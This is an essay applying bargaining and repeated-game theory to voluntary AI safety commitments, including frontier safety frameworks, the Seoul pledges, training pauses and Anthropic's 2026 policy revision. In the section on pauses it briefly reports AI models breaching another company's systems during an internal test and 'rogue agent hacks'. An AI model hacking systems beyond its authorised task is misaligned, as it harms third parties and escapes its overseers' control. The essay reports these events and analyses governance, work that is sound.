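# Outside options and the enforceability of voluntary AI safety commitments

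## What the commitments are and what an outside option is

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to limit its own conduct, which no law requires it to make. Since 2023, most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft, and delay or abandon any model they cannot make safe enough. Few of these promises give a court or regulator any power to punish a breach.

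A promise that no one enforces holds only if leaving it is worse than keeping it. This depends on the party's outside option, which is the best it can get by leaving the arrangement. For a tenant haggling with her landlord, the outside option is the next-best flat she could rent. For a researcher at an AI company, it may be a job with a competitor. For the company, it may be continuing to train models while its rivals hold back, or setting up in a country with looser rules. A defector is a person, company or state that breaks or leaves a commitment it was party to or subject to. The word comes from game theory and implies no blame, since people sometimes have good reasons to leave a bad arrangement.

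### Frameworks, pledges and pauses

The most detailed promises are in documents that companies publish about themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. People in the field now call these documents frontier safety frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and first proposed the idea, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

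Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. In Karnofsky's example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to give a malicious actor advice that creates a substantial chance of the actor producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not even keep the model, which probably means halting development when tests show that a model is approaching the tripwire.

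The appeal of conditional commitments was partly political. They require little of a developer until the condition is met, so people who expected dangerous models soon and people who didn't expect them at all could accept the same wording. The drawback is that the demands come late, when the developer has a powerful model and the most to gain from breaking its commitment.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary everywhere, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Developers still define their own thresholds, however, so the law has more effect on whether they follow their frameworks than on what the frameworks contain.

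Companies have also made pledges to governments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments ranged from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) to research on societal risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they came with no penalties or monitoring mechanism, and finds very uneven compliance in the public record. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not bind a company whose new models were slightly behind the leader's. In the September version, a new model was compared with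 the company's own best model instead.

Sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each was to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, is less strict on paper. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but otherwise leaves the companies to police themselves.

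Pauses and delays are the most demanding kind of restraint, because the developer stops some of its work. In August 2026 OpenAI halted some training for two weeks after several of its models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then disclosed a halt of several weeks following incidents of its own. In November Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks without an incident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives better security and better alignment as the main reasons.

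Amodei calls the broader aim pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities more slowly than a developer could, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for it two months before the delay. But a pause that is already over leaves the developer no commitment to break, and it is little guide to the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. One of Anthropic's November measures does commit the company in advance. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the period is hopelessly short, but Anthropic could at least be caught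 breaking this commitment.

### What makes leaving easy or hard

An outside option is credible if the party could use it and would prefer to do so if the other side refused its demands. An employee who asks for a raise and mentions another job offer has a credible outside option only if the offer exists and she would rather take it than stay at her current pay. Similarly, a company that threatens to move abroad over a new law must be able to move and must prefer moving to accepting the law, and it may meet only one of these conditions.

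A party's exit cost is what it loses by moving, like the fee for ending a phone contract early. In AI, this may be unvested shares (stock that an employee receives only after staying for a set time), chips that a company has to leave behind, or legal penalties. An attractive destination does not help much if the exit cost is ruinous.

An agreement is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside enforcer, if each party prefers to keep it given how the others would respond to a breach. Two neighbours who take turns driving their children to school need no contract, because if one skips turns, the other will stop sharing the driving and the first will have to drive every day. If an AI company breaks a shared commitment, the others can respond by dropping their own restraint, but this hurts the company only if it valued their restraint.

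A contingent commitment binds only if others meet a stated condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several. One applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' standard, and to delay its own development and deployment until it can.

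A promise may achieve little even if everyone who made it keeps it, because others can do the work instead. Displacement, which climate economists call leakage, is the share of one party's restraint that others cancel in this way. Suppose a developer delays a model by six weeks, and a rival that made no such promise releases an equally capable one two weeks after the original date. The delay is then effectively two weeks instead of six, so displacement is two-thirds. A company that expects high displacement has less reason to keep its word, because it expects its sacrifice to achieve little.

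### Who has to hold whom

A company's promise means nothing to outsiders unless it binds the company's own staff. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and they report to the board and to an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Researchers, engineers and executives who dislike a restriction can defect by joining a competitor or founding their own company. If enough of them are willing to leave together, the board may have to give in, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 when nearly all the staff threatened to follow its dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. Staff may also leave because the company is not keeping its promises, and for that case Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

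A company's commitment also has to hold a year or two later, when the company has new competitors, new investors and perhaps new managers. The company doesn't need to go elsewhere to escape the commitment, because it can rewrite the text. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and the February 2026 version separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The board must approve changes, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic undertakes to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. These rules make a retreat visible, but not especially difficult. Companies have a fair reason to keep the power to revise their policies, since tests and safeguards go out of date quickly.

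Each company is tempted to carry on while the others wait. A company that does so keeps its staff, models and chips, and may also gain customers. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as each trying to look more careful than the other without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable product. Companies that never signed a commitment matter just as much, because their progress determines how much a signatory gives up by waiting. Amodei estimates that the gap between the American frontier companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that Chinese models usually trail them by a year at most.

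States have no higher authority to appeal to. In Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but this is more a promise to negotiate than a promise to stop. A state could defect from a firmer agreement by letting its companies cross a threshold or by crossing it in a secret laboratory. A state cannot relocate, so its outside option is what it can build with the people, chips and electricity within its reach, or what it can buy or steal. States also provide the outside options for companies and researchers, who can escape one country's rules only if another country will accept them.

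### People, weights and compute

The value of an outside option depends heavily on what a defector can bring along. Researchers and engineers carry their know-how with them and choose where to use it. An employer can't copy them or lock them in, and a rival has to win them over with money, better facilities or a cause they believe in. Their freedom to choose can favour restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits picked Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.

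Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Karnofsky adds that anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, in which case a single leak permanently removes that safeguard. Insiders are a difficult case because they can leave and take the weights with them. In May 2025 Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers its then-current security standard had to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. It now recommends that the whole industry protect AI that can automate research even from malicious staff with the most access.

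Developers need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, to train and run models. A large data centre takes a long time to build, uses an enormous amount of power and is hard to hide. Compute also depends on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms can obstruct a developer that wants to start again elsewhere, although it has less control over chips already abroad.

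Each of these is worth more when combined with the others. Stolen weights need chips to run on, and they lose value as other developers improve their models. A team that leaves together brings its knowledge but has to find a host with spare compute. Microsoft could make a serious offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 partly because it had plenty of compute.

### Three views

There are three main views on whether such promises can hold. The first is that voluntary commitments fail if rivals are not bound by them, because the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone. The second is that companies can restrain one another through recruits, customers and reputation, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The third looks to governments, which might stop developers from moving away, mainly by controlling compute. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how readily staff and model weights leave,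 how quickly rivals make up for one developer's delay, whether anyone punishes a broken promise, and how many places a constrained developer could move to.

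## How an outside option changes the incentive to keep a promise

Economists have studied unenforced agreements for decades because much of working life depends on them. A manager promises a bonus for good work without writing down what counts as good, and the employee works hard with no guarantee of getting it. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) call such understandings implicit contracts and note that they have to be self-enforcing. A voluntary safety commitment also has to be self-enforcing, and a single inequality describes most of the problem.

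### The basic condition

Suppose several AI companies have promised to hold back, and one of them reconsiders the promise every year. It gets a payoff of c each year it keeps the promise. If it breaks the promise, it gets a larger payoff, d, for one year, because it moves ahead while the others wait. The others then punish it, perhaps by dropping their own restraint, and it gets only p a year if it stays. It can also leave, in which case it loses m once and then gets w each year. These payoffs cover everything the company cares about, including money, its standing and the value it puts on AI going well.

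The company also cares less about later years than about this one. The discount factor, δ (between 0 and 1), is the weight it gives to a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. A payoff of c every year forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1−δ) today. If δ is 0.9, 10 a year forever is worth 100 today.

The company keeps its promise if

c/(1−δ) ≥ d + δ · max( p/(1−δ), w/(1−δ) − m ).

The left side is the value of keeping the promise forever. The right side is the value of breaking it, which is one good year followed by the better of staying under punishment or leaving. The outside option matters because the defector can leave if that is better than being punished.

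Take c = 10, d = 16 and p = 4, and suppose first that the company can't leave. Multiplying both sides of the condition by 1−δ gives 10 ≥ 16 − 12δ, so the promise holds if δ is at least 0.5. The company has to give next year at least half the weight of this year, which is not very demanding.

If the company can leave at no cost and earn 8 a year elsewhere, it will leave after breaking its promise rather than stay and be punished with 4 a year. The condition becomes 10 ≥ 16 − 8δ, so the company keeps its promise only if δ is at least 0.75. The others gain nothing by threatening a payoff below 4, because the company won't be there to receive it. If leaving pays 10 a year, the same as keeping the promise, no δ below 1 is enough, because the company gets 16 once and loses nothing afterwards.

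A modest exit cost can restore much of the incentive to keep the promise. At δ = 0.7 and w = 8, keeping the promise is worth about 33.3 and breaking it about 34.7, so the company breaks it. An exit cost of about 1.9, less than a quarter of the company's yearly earnings outside, is enough to make it keep the promise. When leaving pays 10 a year, the exit cost is the only deterrent, and at the same δ it must be at least 8.6.

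Two assumptions behind these figures make the promise look easier to keep than it may be. The first is that the others notice a breach within a year. If they take two years, the defector gets 16 in both years, and the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 without an exit, and from 0.75 to about 0.87 with an exit worth 8. The second is that the relationship will last. A company that would normally give next year a weight of 0.9, but sees a 20% chance each year that the arrangement will end anyway, has an effective δ of 0.72. This could easily apply to AI, where a developer may expect one company to win a decisive lead, or a government to take over the matter, within a few years. The others must also be willing to punish a breach when it happens, a difficulty central to the economist Scott Barrett's model of treaties.

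### Rivals who never promised anything

Competitors outside the agreement weaken it in a different way. They make keeping the promise less rewarding, since a company that holds back loses customers and recruits to them, but they don't change the punishment for a breach. Suppose this cuts c from 10 to 9. In formal models of AI races, such losses follow from the companies' choices, whereas here the size of the loss is an assumption.

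If the company can't leave, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. If it can leave at no cost for 8 a year, the requirement rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The same loss does more damage in the second case, and the reason is easier to see if the condition for costless exit is rearranged:

δ/(1−δ) · (c − w) ≥ d − c.

The left side is what the company loses in later years by breaking the promise, and the right side is what it gains immediately. Cutting c from 10 to 9 lowers the yearly loss from 2 to 1 and raises the immediate gain from 6 to 7.

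The remedies differ too. A higher exit cost makes it harder to escape punishment, but it doesn't bring back the customers lost to a rival that isn't bound by the commitment. Binding that rival would bring them back, even if leaving remained just as easy.

Unbound rivals do not always undermine a promise, however, because they may also reduce what a company can gain by breaking it or what it can earn elsewhere. If c, d and w all fall by 1, the required δ is still 0.75. Rivals therefore weaken the promise only if they hurt a company that keeps it more than they would hurt one that breaks it. This is plausible if breaking the promise would let the company catch up, and less so if the rivals are already far ahead.

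### When a threat to leave changes the terms

A party may also use its outside option without leaving, by threatening to go unless the others relax the terms. According to the outside option principle in economics, this threat matters only if leaving would be better than the deal on offer. If a tenant pays £900 a month and a similar flat costs £800, the landlord has to come down to about £800 to keep her, but no further.

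Economists had often assumed instead that each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left over, so any improvement in the option brings a better deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this assumption against the principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by a tenth after each round without agreement. The second player could also stop bargaining and take a fixed sum of nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version of the game.

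Under the older rule, called split-the-difference, the second player should get about £4.50 with an option of £2 and £5.50 with an option of £4. Under the outside option principle, also called deal-me-out, the £2 option should make no difference, because the player can expect nearly half of the £7 anyway. The £4 option should raise the player's share only to £4. The agreements fitted deal-me-out better, clustering around an even split when the option was £0 or £2 and around £4 for the second player when it was £4.

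Later experiments support the principle less firmly. The results of Kahn and Murnighan's (1993) *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. In Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), subjects earned the payoffs they would receive if bargaining failed. They responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, which Anbarci and Feltovich connect with a norm of splitting evenly. On the other hand, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, studied unenforced agreements between people who are honest but find temptation hard to resist. Of the four models they tested, a version of deal-me-out did best. The principle seems to be a decent first guess about who can extract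 concessions, but real bargainers often press their advantage less than it implies.

In the worked example, an outside option of 8 gives the company no bargaining power, because it already gets 10 by keeping the promise. But the same option raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.75, because after a breach the company can take 8 instead of the 4 it would get under punishment. An outside option can therefore undermine the promise even when it is too poor to bargain with, so the absence of threats to leave is not much reassurance that the promise will hold.

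If the outside option improves to 11, or if unbound rivals push c below 8, the threat becomes credible and the others have to decide whether to make concessions. Concessions, perhaps looser limits or longer deadlines, raise c and so give the company more reason to keep its promise, but they also make the promise less restrictive.

### Losing a reputation but not much else

People often say that a company will keep its word to protect its reputation. The best-known challenge to this kind of argument comes from research on government debt. Lenders usually can't seize much from a foreign government that stops paying, so economists in the early 1980s argued that governments repaid to protect their reputations, because a country that defaulted would find it hard to borrow again.

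*Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff 1989) proved that this explanation fails for a small country under fairly general conditions. Suppose the country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. When its debt is highest relative to the value of its future output, it can default and put the next payment into foreign assets that pay out when times are bad. This is in effect insurance bought in advance, so the insurer doesn't need to trust the country. The returns help to pay for the next year's insurance, and so on. The country gets at least as much protection this way as it got from its lenders, at a lower cost, so it will default at that point. Lenders can foresee this, so they never lend on reputation alone.

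The argument holds even if lenders remember the default for ever and refuse to make another loan, because the country no longer needs one. Creditors can still lend if they can punish a default directly, for instance by seizing assets or obstructing trade. The country can borrow up to the value of those penalties, and a good record of repayment doesn't raise that limit. In the worked example, this is the case where the company does as well by leaving as by keeping its promise, so only the exit cost deters it from leaving.

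Bulow and Rogoff's result assumes that lenders compete and that the country gains nothing from dealing with any particular one. If changing lenders is expensive, reputation can support debt up to the cost of the change, which Bulow and Rogoff expect to be small. A default might also damage relations outside lending, for example by setting off a trade war. The country could then borrow more, but the cost of the trade war would limit how much.

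An AI company is in a similar position if it has already used its reputation to acquire staff, chips and money, and can keep them after breaking its promise. It has more to lose if it depends on a party that is hard to replace, such as the main supplier of advanced chips or a government that controls permits for data centres, because that party can make the loss of reputation harmful. General disapproval from people the company doesn't deal with has much less effect.

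### Why dismissal is a weak threat in a hot job market

The same problem arises inside companies when an employee is tempted to break a rule. In Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, employers can't watch their staff all the time, and an employee caught shirking loses the job. If there is no unemployment and every employer pays the same, that employee immediately finds an identical job and loses nothing by being fired, so everyone would shirk.

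To make dismissal hurt, an employer pays more than the going wage. But every employer has the same reason to do this, so wages rise everywhere and the advantage disappears. At the higher wages employers hire fewer people, some workers can't find jobs, and the prospect of joining them is what keeps the rest honest. The lowest wage at which nobody shirks is

wage = b + e + (e/q) · (a + s + r),

where b is unemployment benefit, e is the cost of effort to the worker, q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, s is the rate at which people leave jobs for other reasons, and r is the interest rate. Suppose effort costs 1 a year, shirkers get caught after a year on average, there is no benefit, and s and r are both 0.1. If finding a new job takes a year on average, the wage must be at least 2.2. If it takes a month, the wage must be at least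 13.2. As the time to find a job approaches zero, no wage is high enough.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, better detection lowers the required wage, so a company whose staff could easily leave can still enforce its safety rules if it catches breaches quickly. The model assumes that all workers are identical, so a dismissed worker carries no stigma. Shapiro and Stiglitz chose this assumption for simplicity, and it exaggerates how easily a dismissed person can start again. If one AI company fires a researcher for ignoring its safety rules, others might be wary of hiring that person. But a competitor that thinks the rules were silly would attach little stigma to the dismissal, much as the model assumes.

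### Formal rules can help or harm

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed that whether enforceable rules strengthen an informal promise depends on what happens after the promise breaks down. They studied a firm that can pay a worker in two ways. A written contract rewards something a court can measure, such as the number of items produced. An unwritten bonus depends on the manager's judgement of the work, and the firm may be tempted not to pay it. At Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker they use as an example, workers earned piece rates but typically received half their pay as a bonus based on qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

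The firm pays the bonus if the profit it expects from being trusted exceeds the profit it could make without trust by at least the bonus times the interest rate. This is the rearranged condition from the worked example in different notation. The profit the firm could make without trust is the important term because a written contract can increase it.

If the written contract would be profitable on its own, making its measurements more accurate improves the firm's position after it breaks a promise to pay an unwritten bonus, so the firm has less to fear from cheating. If the measurements become accurate enough, the firm cannot credibly promise any unwritten bonus, even one that would have produced a better result than the written contract. But if the written contract would be unprofitable on its own, a firm that loses its workers' trust has to close. More accurate measurement then makes the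 continuing relationship more valuable without improving the firm's position after cheating, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus.

Baker and colleagues give a numerical example, with an interest rate of 8%, in which better measurement can either reduce or increase the unwritten bonus. They use a variance to measure how badly the written contract distorts the worker's effort, with zero meaning no distortion. When the variance is below about 0.9, the written contract is so good that the unwritten bonus disappears. Between 0.9 and about 3.2, better measurement reduces the bonus. Above 3.2, the written contract would lose money on its own, and better measurement increases the bonus.

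For AI, this suggests that a weak safety law could make voluntary promises less reliable. If complying with the law satisfies customers and officials, a company can drop its stricter promises and still do reasonably well. If a company can't operate at all without public trust, a law that makes its work more valuable or easier to check should make its promises more reliable. This is an analogy from a model of one firm and one worker. Baker and colleagues' case studies are consistent with the model but don't test it closely. The analogy is still a good reason to ask what a company would have left after breaking its promise, before assuming that any rule is better than none.

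### Making newcomers wait

The losses described so far fall on a defector at the point of leaving. A defector can also lose out afterwards, if new partners treat all newcomers cautiously. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, studied people who can always abandon a partner and start again with someone new. Cooperation can still survive if every new relationship begins with a "bond", a period in which both partners get less than they will later. Someone who cheats has to go through this period again with each new partner.

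The wait doesn't have to be very long for the promise to hold. In the earlier case, the outside option paid 10 a year, the same as keeping the promise, and no δ below 1 was enough. If newcomers instead get 4 a year for their first two years and 10 after that, the promise holds when δ is at least about 0.62. With three years at 4, a δ of about 0.54 is enough, which is close to the 0.5 required when nobody can leave.

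But two new partners would both prefer to skip the wait. Each knows that everyone else insists on it, which would be enough to keep them both honest, so they could cooperate fully at once. If every pair reasons this way, there is no wait left to deter cheating. In Kranton's model, new partners are no longer tempted to skip the wait if they are uncertain enough about how much the other cares about the future, because they then have their own reason to be careful.

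In *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, Ghosh and Ray (1996) model a population in which nobody knows how a new partner behaved in the past, and some people are so short-sighted that they always cheat. Relationships therefore begin with a test and become fully cooperative only if both sides pass. The short-sighted people make cooperation possible, because without them nobody would need to test strangers, and a cheater could leave a relationship and lose nothing. Cheating becomes less attractive if each far-sighted person gives more weight to the future, but having more far-sighted people in the population makes strangers less risky partners, which makes it easier to start again after cheating.

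Rival AI companies are not always as cautious as these models assume. A company that is short of skilled people may waive any trial period for a well-known researcher, and if it dislikes the restrictions that the researcher broke, it may count the breach in the researcher's favor. Such a company is more like Kranton's new partners, who would rather skip the wait, than Ghosh and Ray's suspicious strangers. Investors and governments that have to commit large sums or sensitive information may be more careful.

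### Partners can leave too

An outside option can also make cheating less attractive, because the people who are cheated can leave too. García, van Veelen and colleagues (2024) describe both effects in repeated games. If players can end a partnership and find someone new, a defector can escape punishment, but a cooperative player can also get away from a defector.

A disputed historical example comes from China, where the government forced almost everyone in the countryside into communes in 1958. One of the worst famines in history followed. In 1990 the economist Justin Yifu Lin argued that losing the right to leave was part of the reason. In his account, farmers who could no longer leave a collective full of shirkers had no way to discipline them, so they shirked too. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) reports that other economists have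 argued both for and against this explanation.

Shen and colleagues then examined the general idea in an evolutionary model, where players tend to copy successful strategies. Each player can cooperate, defect or leave for a small, certain payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives them nothing. If players meet only once, everyone ends up leaving, however small the payoff for doing so. If they meet repeatedly, or know one another's reputations, the option to leave helps cooperation. Players in a population of defectors switch to leaving because it has a higher payoff than mutual defection, and cooperation then does better than leaving.

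The results were less encouraging when players met only their neighbours on a grid. With a moderate temptation to defect, cooperators took over completely only if leaving paid between about 0.49 and 0.52. Below that range, cooperators, defectors and leavers kept displacing one another in cycles, and above it everyone left. The right to leave can therefore support cooperation, but it may end cooperation if leaving pays much more than half as much as cooperating.

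Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, found a stronger effect in groups that share a common fund. In each round, a member can pay in, take part without paying, or sit out for a fixed payoff and come back later. The fund multiplies the payments and divides the result equally among those taking part. In a group of three whose members can't sit out, a standard cooperative strategy is stable only if the multiplier is at least 1.5. If members can sit out, some strategies are stable at multipliers as low as about 1.29. After a defection, players using these strategies sit out one round and contribute nothing in another, in either order, then cooperate again. These strategies made up less than 1% of the simple strategies available, but the population used them more than 96% of the time.

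Here too, the new strategies are stable only if the payoff from sitting out is low enough. If the fund multiplies payments by 1.4, a member who pays in 1 gains 0.4 when everyone cooperates, and the payoff from sitting out must be no more than about 0.27.

Being able to leave can also protect someone who doesn't know whom they are dealing with. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein studied players who have limited time to think and try to do as well as possible in the worst case. An uncooperative player can drag a cooperative one into mutual defection when players can't change partners. If they can, the cooperative player has the advantage because the threat to find someone else is credible. However, one of their supporting results requires a new partner to be available immediately, which they admit is unrealistic.

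Experiments with people point to smaller effects than either group of models. Wilson and Wu, in *At-Will Relationships*, let subjects leave a repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the payoff for leaving. When both partners had the same outside option, its value barely affected how often they cooperated. It mainly affected whether they punished each other by defecting or by leaving, depending on which served them better. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) found that in joint projects where people lost little by leaving, too many left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and didn't want to be left alone. A commitment among AI companies could fail in the same way if each expects the others to drop out and wants to leave first.

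Which of the two results holds depends on how well a known defector can do after the relationship ends. In the common-fund model, the groups never change, so when the other members sit out, the defector has nobody to exploit and gets the same small payoff as they do. But a defaulting country can find a bank that will take its deposits, and in a labour market without unemployment a dismissed worker finds another job at once. In the worked example, partners who walk away reduce p, the payoff from staying after a breach. This helps only if w, the payoff from going elsewhere, is well below c for someone who has broken a promise.

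Having to find new partners discourages a party from breaking a promise only if newcomers lose out by having to wait, or if the potential partners would both learn of the breach and mind it. AI companies' breaches often become public, so it is harder to ensure that someone minds. A customer who disapproves can punish a developer by switching, but only if a more careful developer sells something nearly as good.

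## The case that commitments fail while rivals stay free

On the first view, a developer that holds back alone loses its place at the frontier and does little to improve safety. Even a company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe could reach this conclusion. Anthropic, which had made the best-known promise to pause, gave this reasoning when it dropped the promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's argument

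In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from acting together but nobody can get the result alone. Its premise is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do, so a company that makes its own models safe can still suffer from a disaster caused by another company's model. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

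In the worked example, this means that unbound rivals reduce c, the payoff from keeping the promise, even for a company that values only safety, because the world faces the risk anyway and the company has less influence over it.

The total risk depends on every company, but one company's share can still be large, especially if its models are among the most capable. The claim that one company's pause wouldn't slow the frontier also holds only if rivals are close behind, because a company with a long lead slows the frontier by stopping. Anthropic accepts this, and still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

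The claim about safety research depends on how long the pause lasts. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keeping its existing models available during one. Such a company could move people to safety work and would still have fairly recent models to study. But after several years, its researchers would be studying models far behind those others were building.

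Anthropic's argument also assumes that rivals would not respond to a pause with restraint of their own, which a company cannot test without pausing. Williams and Freund question this assumption in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published on the website of the research organisation GovAI that gives only their own views. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to address the collective action problem.

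### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

The 2023 policy was much stricter about competitors. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. If a rival's model poses a catastrophic risk, the policy said, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, if AI could help avert the catastrophe.

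Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. From the second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, a careless competitor was enough to trigger it. Under the May 2025 version, the last before the change, Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and would resume only when that security was in place. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

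Version 3.0 applies this reasoning by separating what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The measures it plans to take alone include its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 made security strong enough to resist theft by states a recommendation and dropped the general promise to pause.

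Williams and Freund point out that the new wording changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors did less. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if its competitors do more or it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the competitors are doing, because the weaker safeguards now stay in force instead of the stronger ones.

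Anthropic promised more disclosure in place of the pause. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger from its models. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

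### The reasons that had little to do with rivals

Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it gave three reasons why the old one had become hard to keep.

The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. But passing those tests didn't show that the models were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

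The second reason was that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger as models became more capable, and would help impose safeguards on everyone. The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements on its own. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

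These reasons make the change weaker evidence for the first view than it may seem. Whether a biology test gives a clear result doesn't depend on rivals, and a company with no competitors would still struggle to keep out the best-equipped intelligence services. Competition does explain why Anthropic was unwilling to stop until it had solved these problems. But by its own account, no reckless rival had yet put it in the position it feared, so the episode shows that Anthropic gave up a promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

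### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors use similar reasoning in their frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. The company set no specific trigger and warned only that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

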